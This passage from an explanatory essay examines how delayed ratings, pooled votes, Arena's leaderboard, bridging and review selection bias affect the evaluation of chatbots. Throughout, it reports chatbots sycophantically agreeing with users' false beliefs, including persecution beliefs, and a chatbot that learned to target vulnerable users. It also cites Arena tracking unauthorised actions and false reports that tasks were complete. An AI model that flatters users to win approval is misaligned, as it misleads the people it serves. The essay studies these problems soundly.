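| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would think the two chatbots were about equally good and might release the worse one. Their hindsight ratings differ by more than a point. This is good evidence for using hindsight ratings to choose between models, because the people in the study judged finished models. It is less direct evidence for training on real people's hindsight, because an AI gave the training feedback. Liang and colleagues checked that AI against human judges, and its preferred store matched the majority choice in all ten scenarios they tried, though ten is a small sample.

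The study also made hindsight unusually easy. Each shopper had one absolute requirement, and moments after she decided, the researchers showed her a simulated outcome that made clear whether the product met it. The typical participant finished the whole session in about five minutes. The bakery owner can't see so directly whether the chatbot's advice worked, because her takings also depend on the rent, the weather and her bread. Six months later, she may not remember exactly what the advice was.

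Users can also miss a harm in hindsight if they never see the alternative. The paper reports a failure in which two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that a simulated customer needed, one at $770 and the other at $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain about spending an extra $180.

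Advice not to act raises the same problem. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked the woman out of opening a bakery that would have thrived, she wouldn't have found out, so she would have no reason to lower her rating. Later ratings are therefore better at catching bad encouragement than bad discouragement. This helps against flattery, but a chatbot trained on such ratings could become too cautious.

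### What Claude's users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest real-life study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might "disempower" the user. By this they mean leaving her with false beliefs, leading her to moral judgments that aren't really her own, or having her act against her own values.

An AI model labelled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated about one in 1,300 as having severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs, most often because Claude had sycophantically agreed with what the user already thought. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.

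To find out what users thought of such exchanges, the researchers applied the same labels to a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether that potential concerned beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

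(A reward model need not copy this preference. The team used one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited disempowering replies. The share of disempowering answers barely changed, so the reward model didn't encourage them much, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.)

The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude had written for them to a partner or relative, and came back upset. One typical remark was "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average in these cases and in those where users had adopted Claude's moral judgments. But where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average.

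The low approval among people who had acted resembles the shopping result in a real-world setting, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the labelling model recognised these cases partly by their expressions of regret. People who write that they regret following advice tend to click thumbs-down, and people who acted and were pleased would mostly not be in the group. The study also compares different conversations instead of following the same person before and after acting, and it misses anyone who acted, regretted it and never returned to that conversation. As Anthropic notes in its summary, people who leave feedback may not resemble other users and probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences.

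The high approval among people with false beliefs also partly reflects how those people were identified. The signs that somebody had adopted a belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and grateful users are likely to give high ratings. We shouldn't put much weight on the size of either gap.

Even so, the false believers expose a problem that a better sample would not fix. Some of them had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most still expressed belief instead of regret. In the shopping experiment, the researchers told buyers the truth about their purchase, which brought the inflated b back into line with p. Outside an experiment, a user has to work out the truth from events, and she interprets those events using beliefs that the chatbot may have given her. If Claude convinces a man that his colleagues are conspiring against him and he confronts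 them, their coldness afterwards will look like confirmation. Having seen the outcome, he will sincerely report that the advice was excellent.

This limits any method that relies on users' later testimony, whether it collects stars, written reviews or interviews. Waiting longer won't help if the belief lasts, and training on later approval might even reward a model for making it last. To catch these cases, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's interpretation, such as an independent check on whether the claims were true.

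### The same advice, days or weeks later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate the same AI conversation twice during everyday use. They built a browser extension, BITE, that detected when someone consulted a chatbot about one of nine practical topics, such as travel or homework, and prompted them for a rating. If the person later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, BITE showed the conversation again and requested a second rating, which is very close to a hindsight rating.

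Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32. Accuracy ratings changed less often, but 20 of the 23 changes were downward. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, then lowered her rating after a colleague told her the policy had since been repealed.

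Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.045). The team tested five qualities, so even if none had really changed, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one passing the usual threshold, assuming the tests were independent. The ratings also came from only eight people, and 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework and assignments. An email on the same topic doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice, and two days is too short for most important decisions to play out. The repeated surveys may also have changed people's judgment. One participant said they made her more aware of how affirming chatbots are. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable after it has happened.

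A falling rating may also just reflect fading enthusiasm. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people set goals with a chatbot or a questionnaire, or were in a control group. The chatbot's help did some good. At first, people who used it were more willing than the control group to recommend their experience, by 0.86 standard deviations, but two weeks later the gap was only 0.32. To a developer who had only the chatbot group's ratings, a decline like this could look like users discovering that the advice was poor.

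A much larger trial shows a second way to misread later ratings. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group chatted about hobbies, though they often got some advice too. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better.

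About three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem had followed the AI's advice. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The hobby group showed the same gap, so the gap is not strong evidence that the personal advice worked. People who had received personal advice also rated it no more helpful overall than the hobby group rated theirs, and their well-being was no better at the follow-up.

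People who are ready to change something may tend both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. People who say they followed the advice may also like to say it helped. Either way, a satisfied review from someone who acted on advice is weak evidence that the advice was good, unless the developer can compare it with reviews from similar people who got different advice.

In the trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between GPT-4o's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis linked more flattery with more following. People who followed the advice also tended to give higher ratings later. If both links are causal, which the study can't show, flattery could improve a chatbot's later reviews by getting more people to follow its advice.

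Longer use alone doesn't seem to make a sycophantic AI less appealing either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had no AI. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, and how helpful people found the conversations statistically explained about half of it. Participants were reporting whom they would like to ask, not rating advice that had gone wrong, so some might have changed their minds after a clear failure.

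### How memory and pride affect the verdict

Psychologists have studied retrospective judgments for decades, mostly in settings that don't involve AI. People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule), and give little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect). *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes how both patterns emerged from experiments on unpleasant experiences, including medical procedures. A review of a chatbot might reflect one brilliant business plan and last night's conversation more than months of mediocre help.

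This is probably a bigger problem for a review written the next day than for one written after six months. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and endings weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, as people rely more on general knowledge of it than on its details. The peak-end rule is also less accurate for ordinary life. When people looked back on a whole day, their time-weighted average feeling predicted their verdict best, and the end of the day hardly mattered. So the bakery owner's six-month review may fairly summarize her general opinion of the chatbot, but it wouldn't identify the reply that misled her. That is a good reason to show users the old exchange, as BITE does.

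Outcome bias is more troublesome because it comes from the same information that is supposed to improve the rating. People judge a decision more favourably when it turned out well, even if luck made the difference. In a 1988 study, Baron and Hershey described medical decisions, such as a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation. Participants knew the same risk as the doctor, but still rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication of that experiment, notes that the original research found the bias in people's judgments of their own decisions as well as other people's.

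Suppose the chatbot flattered the bakery owner's reckless plan, and the shop then prospered because a rival closed. She would probably give the flattery five stars. If the chatbot had instead persuaded her to hold back half her savings, she might now resent it for slowing her down. Good advice leads to good outcomes more often than bad advice does, so ratings based on outcomes are still informative, but less so when more luck is involved. Luck played almost no part in the shopping experiment, because the chatbot could look up whether a television had 8K.

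People also have a stake in their own past choices. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes the usual experiment on this, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. One explanation is that a hard choice is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that they chose well.

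However, the standard version of this experiment has a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen pointed out and Izuma and Murayama (2013) review in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Ratings are imprecise, so a participant who gave two items the same score may have slightly preferred one all along. She will tend to choose that one and also to rate it higher the second time, even if choosing it didn't change her preference. The effect may therefore be smaller than decades of results suggest.

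Other experiments show that people readily justify choices, even ones they never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which experimenters secretly swapped the jam a participant had picked for another, and participants then justified choosing the substitute. The reasons a user gives in a written review for liking a piece of advice may likewise be ones she worked out afterwards.

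When advice goes badly, outcome bias leads users to judge it more harshly, while self-justification leads them to defend it. The failed bakery makes the chatbot's encouragement look foolish, but the owner staked her savings on that encouragement, so criticising it means criticising herself, and she may prefer to blame the landlord. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues had no such reason to defend their purchases, because the researchers had given them the requirement and they hadn't spent their own money. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 may therefore be larger than a developer would see among users who had more to lose by admitting a mistake.

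## What does pooling many judgments fix, and what does it leave?

Luck can distort a single later review, but good and bad luck largely cancel out across thousands of bakers' reviews. Averaging can't cancel anything that pushes most people's ratings in the same direction, as flattery does.

### Averaging a flattered crowd

Suppose each person's rating of a chatbot is the sum of three parts:

rating = q + b + e

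Here q is the chatbot's true quality, b is the bonus it gets for flattery, and e is individual noise, such as the rater's mood, strictness or luck. The noise averages zero, with a standard deviation of s. If n people rate the chatbot independently, their average is q + b plus leftover noise with a standard deviation of s/√n. A hundred raters cut the noise to a tenth and 10,000 cut it to a hundredth, but the bonus stays the same size however many people rate.

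An honest model might have a quality of 0.6 and no bonus, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2. As ratings accumulate, the honest model's average settles at 0.6 and the flattering model's at 0.7, so the worse model wins. If a delay cuts the bonus to 0.05, the flattering model's average falls to 0.55 and the honest model wins. The table shows how often the honest model would win if s is 0.5 and the noise follows a bell curve.

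| Ratings per model | Immediate ratings (bonus 0.2) | Delayed ratings (bonus 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 53% |
| 10 | 33% | 59% |
| 100 | 8% | 76% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 99% |

Collecting more immediate ratings only makes a developer more likely to choose the wrong model. On these numbers, one delayed rating of each model would be more useful than a thousand immediate ones.

For the better model to win, the delay has to cut the bonus below 0.1, the quality gap between the models. If the bonus only fell to 0.12, the flattering model would still win, and adding raters would again make the wrong result look more certain. These figures are invented, but the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that the bonus can shrink a lot. If users never discover that the advice was bad, the bonus may not shrink at all.

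Delayed ratings may also be noisier, since they reflect luck in what happened afterward. If s doubles to 1, pooling a thousand delayed ratings identifies the honest model 87% of the time instead of 99%, though more raters can make up the difference. Delay and pooling work well together because delay may replace some of the bias with noise, which pooling can reduce.

The same problem arises when a developer trains on pooled judgments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that if raters' bias makes a reward model favour agreement, training against it can amplify the bias. Under light training, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can raise sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

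Best-of-N sampling can quickly amplify a bias that raters share. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false claim in 30% of its drafts, and the reward model scores every agreeing draft above every correction. If the developer shows users the highest-scoring of eight independent drafts, users will see agreement 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time. If only one draft in a thousand agreed, they would see it 0.8% of the time. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the reward model would only learn the raters' bias more precisely.

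Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. But a developer who wants to penalise only agreement with false claims has to find out which claims are false, and the average rating doesn't contain that information.

### When 10,000 raters are worth 20

The s/√n rule assumes that raters' errors are independent. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

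s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With 10,000 raters and a correlation of r = 0.05, the bracket comes to about 501, so the variance is about s²/20 and the crowd carries roughly as much information as 20 independent raters. In general, a correlated group is never worth more than 1/r independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026). The first 1,000 raters are worth 19.6 independent raters, so the other 9,000 add the equivalent of less than half an independent rater.

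A correlation this small would be hard to notice in any pair of raters. It could come from a news story about AI that everyone read that week, or from a recession that hurt every new bakery. If the developer treated the 10,000 ratings as independent, with s at 0.5, she would calculate a standard error of 0.005. The actual standard error would be 0.11, larger than the gap between the two models in the example.

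Comparing models side by side removes some of this error. If the developer randomly assigns users to two chatbots over the same months, a recession should lower both averages by a similar amount and have little effect on the difference between them. That difference still includes the flattery bonus, because only one of the chatbots flatters users.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when shared working conditions affect paid raters' judgment, the raters may all err in the same direction, so quality checks based on agreement don't remove the bias either.

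Developers could replace some human raters with AI judges, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected number below one for independent errors. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, even with access to the correct answers.

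### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a mathematical basis for the idea that large groups judge well. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing correctly. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

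With three voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 voters, the probability is about 98%. But the theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p is below 0.5. If p is 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters and only about 2% with 101.

Flattery can push p below one half. In the example above, someone who gave each model one immediate rating would favour the honest one only 44% of the time. There is some evidence of this among real users, whose votes favour agreement most strongly when they have made an invalid moral claim. When people can check the answer themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs, p is probably well above one half, so a large vote should work well.

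Voters' judgments are also not independent, which limits the majority's accuracy even when p is high enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses voters who share one hidden influence, and finds that the majority's error rate does not fall to zero as the group grows. In a model of this kind, if each voter is right 60% of the time and the correlation between their underlying judgments is 0.05, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of about 87% as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is about 71%.

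Unanimity is also less reassuring when judgments are correlated. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they should all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations for *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), this happened on about one question in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

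Condorcet also assumed that the same option is correct for everyone. But a poet and a programmer can reasonably prefer different chatbots, and in that case a majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

### Tens of millions of votes on Arena

The largest public example of pooled judgment about AI is Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, before taking its current name in January 2026. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Arena also sells a service to companies, including the AI labs it ranks. Its *$100M in eight months* reports annualised revenue of over $100 million from that service.

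On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the public ranking, which prevents a famous brand from swaying the result. The vote is still momentary approval, since the visitor hasn't yet acted on either answer.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, but it gives each AI model one overall score instead of scoring individual answers. It ranks models by score and publishes a "rank spread" for each, the best and worst rank the model could have given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. This uncertainty shrinks as votes accumulate. With 10,000 votes between two models, the standard error of a win rate is about half a percentage point. But the rank spread doesn't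 cover errors that voters share, so a model that won votes by flattery could have a very precise score.

Arena's researchers have tried to measure some of these shared preferences and subtract them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the style of the answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B + style effects)))

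The style effects cover each answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. For length, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates how strongly voters favour each feature, and the adjusted scores show how models would compare if their answers had the same style.

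Length was the dominant factor, and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In the rating model above, the researchers estimated and removed part of b, but they may have removed some of q as well. For example, a good answer to a reasoning question may be long because it works through each step, and the adjustment can't fully separate the value of the explanation from its length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials to resolve it.

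In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used an AI model to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for style and tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which had a plainer manner.

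The 64% figure exaggerates the effect of tone, because the answers came from different models and the more cheerful ones may also have been better. Once the researchers accounted for length and formatting, a very positive tone had a coefficient of about 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

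Neither analysis measured sycophancy, since a cheerful answer can still correct the user. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer, finding that Arena voters lean modestly towards agreement. Arena could add agreement to its formula as another style effect, but this would also penalise models for agreeing with users who were right. To avoid that, it would need a separate term for agreement with invalid claims, which would require judging whether each claim is valid.

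Asking voters about accuracy separately may not be enough. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, significantly improved the judgments of AI evaluators, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers.

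Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias from the scores if nobody has thought to look for it, and Arena keeps finding new biases as it collects votes in new ways. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias.

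The company has also begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signs such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. In a separate test of more than 80 models, Arena found that the share of nonsensical premises each model clearly challenged ranged from 2% to 91%. Measures like these could expose faults that voters like or overlook. But the agent rankings still use only evidence from while the agent is working, so they would not reflect the failure of a bakery six months later.

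### Averages and worst-group scores

An average rating can hide serious harm even when flattery doesn't inflate it. Suppose 98% of users rate a chatbot 0.8 and the other 2%, whom it has badly misled, rate it 0.1. It averages 0.786, so it ranks above a chatbot that everyone rates 0.75. The worry is realistic because, in simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

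A developer could instead rank chatbots by their worst-group score, which is the lowest average rating any group of users gives them. In this example, the harmful chatbot would score 0.1 and lose to the other, which would score 0.75.

Whether a worst-group score helps against flattery depends on when people give their ratings. Suppose 80% of users have sound plans and 20% have bad ones. A flattering chatbot praises every plan, while an honest chatbot criticises the bad plans. Right after the conversation, both groups rate the flatterer 0.75. The honest chatbot gets 0.8 from people with sound plans and 0.4 from people with bad plans, who are disappointed. Later, the people whose bad plans it criticised come to appreciate it and raise their rating to 0.7, while those whose bad plans the flatterer praised lower theirs to 0.2.

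| | Honest chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate average | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Immediate worst-group score | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Delayed average | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Delayed worst-group score | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The worst-group score greatly widens the flatterer's lead when ratings are immediate, because the unhappiest people are those who have just heard an unwelcome truth. If the ratings are delayed, it strongly favours the honest chatbot. Switching to worst-group scores without also delaying the ratings could therefore make sycophancy worse.

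The method also requires the developer to identify the right groups, and people don't usually label themselves as gullible or as having a bad business plan. Small groups give noisy averages. A group that makes up 2% of 1,000 reviewers has 20 people, so with s at 0.5 its average has a standard error of 0.11. If 50 such groups were equally satisfied, the lowest average would still typically fall about 0.25 below the true figure by chance. A worst-group score also detects only harm that people report. Someone who still believes a chatbot's false story about his colleagues may rate the chatbot very highly, so his group wouldn't stand out.

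### Would bridging filter out flattery?

Bridging methods reward approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Approval from the larger political camp alone isn't enough for a note to be shown.

At the core of the system is a formula that predicts how each rater will judge each note:

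predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates these quantities from the ratings themselves, so nobody has to label raters as left-wing or right-wing. If one set of raters tends to like the notes that another set dislikes, the algorithm gives the two sets opposite viewpoint scores. Approval that follows this divide goes into the last term. The remaining approval counts as general helpfulness, and X shows notes that score high enough on it. The fitting procedure also penalises large helpfulness scores more heavily than large viewpoint scores, so a note needs good evidence of broad appeal to be shown.

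Bridging can rank replies differently from an average. In a simplified example, 80% of raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint score of +1, and 20% to another, with a score of −1. The example omits the penalties and differences in generosity, and counts the overall average as part of helpfulness. A chatbot reply that attacks the smaller camp gets 0.9 from the majority and 0.3 from the minority. Its average is 0.78, but its helpfulness is only 0.6, halfway between the two camps' ratings, because the viewpoint term accounts for the 0.3 difference between its helpfulness and each camp's rating. A fair reply that gets 0.65 from both camps has a helpfulness of 0.65, so bridging ranks it above the attacking reply even though its average is lower.

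Bridging would therefore work against a reply that flatters one side at the other's expense, if people from both sides rate it. But a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so it can tell a left-wing user that her politics are sensible and a right-wing user that his are. If each user rates only their own conversation and gives it 0.75, the chatbot gets 0.75 from both camps. The algorithm would treat this as broad appeal and rank the flattering chatbot above the fair one.

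Much flattery has nothing to do with politics. Bakers of every political persuasion enjoy hearing that their plan is well thought out, so bridging would score the encouraging reply as generally helpful. The way the algorithm works suggests that bridging would remove partisan flattery but leave most personal flattery in place.

Asking a wider range of people may still help for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools of annotators as one way to reduce sycophancy, because their five-country group showed almost no overall preference for agreement. They did not test bridging, since they didn't score answers by agreement across camps.

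A developer could adapt bridging to personal advice by choosing raters whose interests differ from the user's. If a chatbot tells a man that he was right to shout at his wife, his wife could rate the same reply, which would score well only if it satisfied both of them. For the bakery plan, the second rater might be the partner who shares the savings account. This would make it harder for a reply to score well by flattering one person in ways that harm another, but the user would have to let somebody else read a private conversation. It also wouldn't help if both partners were already set on opening the bakery.

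## Who writes reviews, and who stays silent?

Most people who use a chatbot don't rate it, though the averages discussed so far assume that everyone does. Users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about one reply in a thousand. A developer who collected reviews after six months would likewise hear only from people who cared enough to write. If those people differ from the rest, their average rating won't represent all users, an error called selection bias.

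Bias can enter reviews at two points. People who expect to like a product are more likely to try it, which produces purchase bias (or its equivalent for a free product). Some users are then more likely than others to review it, which produces reporting bias. A baker who dislikes flattery may try a chatbot once and never return to ask it about her savings. Another may use it for months, find it neither wonderful nor terrible, and see no reason to write a review.

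### Fans and critics on Amazon

In 2005, over 70% of Amazon ratings in each of three categories (books, DVDs and videos) were four or five stars, according to *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007), which used more than four million ratings. For most products, a bar chart of the ratings looked like a J, with some ratings at one star, few in the middle and a great many at five.

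To test whether customers really had such extreme tastes, the researchers gave a music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. They then compared the 60 ratings they received with Amazon's ratings of the same CD.

| | Students asked to rate the CD | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Gave five stars | 3% | almost half |
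| Gave one star | 7% | 17% |

Most students thought the CD was middling, an opinion that was much rarer on Amazon. The students with the strongest opinions also said they would be most willing to post a review there, which fits the idea that people write reviews to "brag or moan". But this was only one CD, and unlike Amazon's customers, the students had neither chosen it nor paid for it. Purchase bias and reporting bias may both contribute to the difference in ratings, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

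Purchase bias can also change over time, because the keenest customers tend to arrive first. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books from publication until the paperback came out or the study ended. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest. Across all the books, the average of the ratings posted so far roughly followed

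average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156 × weeks since publication)

A typical book started at about 4.3 stars and lost half of its early advantage in four or five weeks. Li and Hitt attribute this to fans of the writer's earlier books buying the new one first. Ratings were indeed more likely to fall if the writer had published more books before. Reviews by writers' friends don't seem to explain the pattern, since leaving out each book's first five reviews made almost no difference.

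For 427 of the books, the average rating dropped about 0.16 stars below its long-run level, typically between the sixth and nineteenth weeks. Li and Hitt think some readers trusted the fans' praise, bought a book that didn't suit them and then said so in their own reviews. If they are right, readers don't fully allow for who wrote the early reviews.

Reviews of a new chatbot version could have the same problem. If enthusiasts switch first, a developer who compares a month of reviews for the new version with a year of reviews for the old one may mistake enthusiasm for improvement. Comparing each version's first month would be fairer, provided that similar people took them up. But this is an inference from bookselling, and early reviews could also be biased downward, since Li and Hitt note that early buyers of some commercial software may be especially sensitive to its defects.

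### What silence meant on eBay

In 2002, eBay buyers and sellers could leave feedback on each other after a sale. Dellarocas and Wood analysed 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (2006). Buyers left feedback on 68% of the sales, and 99% of that feedback was positive. The researchers suspected that many of the silent buyers were unhappy.

Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers left feedback on 74% of the sales where the seller did so, but on only 48% of the others. This could mean that mediocre sales disappointed both sides, who then said nothing, or that one person's comment prompted the other to reply. Dellarocas and Wood used the order and timing of the comments to separate these explanations, and assumed that traders either told the truth or stayed silent. They then estimated how many buyers were satisfied, and how likely each kind of buyer was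 to comment if the seller hadn't yet done so.

| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of sales | Chance of leaving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The last figure is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 52% to 97%) because so few buyers were very dissatisfied. But the estimates suggest that a fifth of buyers were mildly dissatisfied and hardly any of them said so. Some people probably kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Once a seller had posted positive feedback and could no longer retaliate, very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became less likely to complain, perhaps because they wanted to return the favour.

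Complaints also arrived later than praise, since traders usually tried to settle a dispute before complaining. A developer who stopped collecting reviews too early might miss similar late complaints.

Chatbots don't rate their users, so users may be more willing to criticise them without fear of a bad rating in return. But this also means a developer couldn't copy Dellarocas and Wood's method, which needs feedback from both sides. Microsoft cites their study and earlier work by Hu and colleagues in its design guidance for AI products. It warns that users with moderate views may not leave feedback, and recommends supplementing users' feedback with other data if this happens.

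Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found a simpler way to use silence. eBay's usual score divided a seller's positive ratings by all the ratings buyers had left. Nosko and Tadelis divided the positive ratings by all the seller's sales instead, so a silent buyer lowered the seller's score. Suppose two sellers each have 80 positive ratings and no negative ones, but one has made 100 sales and the other 160. Both score 100% on the usual measure, but they score 80% and 50% on the new one.

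The average seller scored over 99% on the usual measure and about 64% on the new one, which also varied much more between sellers. The researchers then tested the new measure in a large experiment on eBay, where search results favoured high-scoring sellers for a randomly chosen group of shoppers. Those shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again than shoppers who saw the ordinary results. Buyers' silence was evidently useful for deciding which sellers to promote.

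Meta's researchers similarly counted silence against a reply, and their chatbot ended up saying goodbye too often. Silence tells us about quality only if better answers make people more likely to respond. The eBay experiment also judged success by whether shoppers returned, which is a poor test for sycophancy, though reasonable for judging sellers.

### When readers can still learn the truth

A self-selected set of reviews is not necessarily useless. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, worked out mathematically when readers can see through the selection. In their model, a product's quality is either 0 or 1, and a customer's satisfaction is

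satisfaction = her taste for this kind of product + luck + quality − price

A customer knows her taste before buying but learns how satisfied she is only afterwards. She buys if her taste plus the quality she expects based on the reviews is at least as high as the price, assuming luck averages zero. She then leaves a good review, a bad one or none, depending on her satisfaction.

Suppose that tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price is 1, and the product is bad, with a quality of 0. If early reviews lead people to expect a quality of 0.9, everyone with a taste above 0.1 buys it. Their average satisfaction is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, and they complain. If expected quality then drops to 0.2, only people with a taste above 0.8 still buy it, and average satisfaction rises to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The reviews improve even though the product has not changed, because the remaining buyers are the people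 most inclined to like it.

A reader who sees the full history of reviews can allow for this selection by working out who would still have been buying at each point and treating praise from devoted fans as weaker evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that readers with the full history learn the true quality under mild assumptions. Readers who see only summary figures, such as the share of good reviews, can't correct for the selection in the same way, and are sure to learn the true quality only under stricter assumptions.

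In the basic model, the full history also records customers who didn't buy and buyers who didn't review. Real shoppers rarely see either group. An article on the site 360info points out that shoppers can't tell whether a product with no feedback had no buyers or many buyers who didn't care enough to comment. An AI developer has an advantage because it can count how many people used each version and when.

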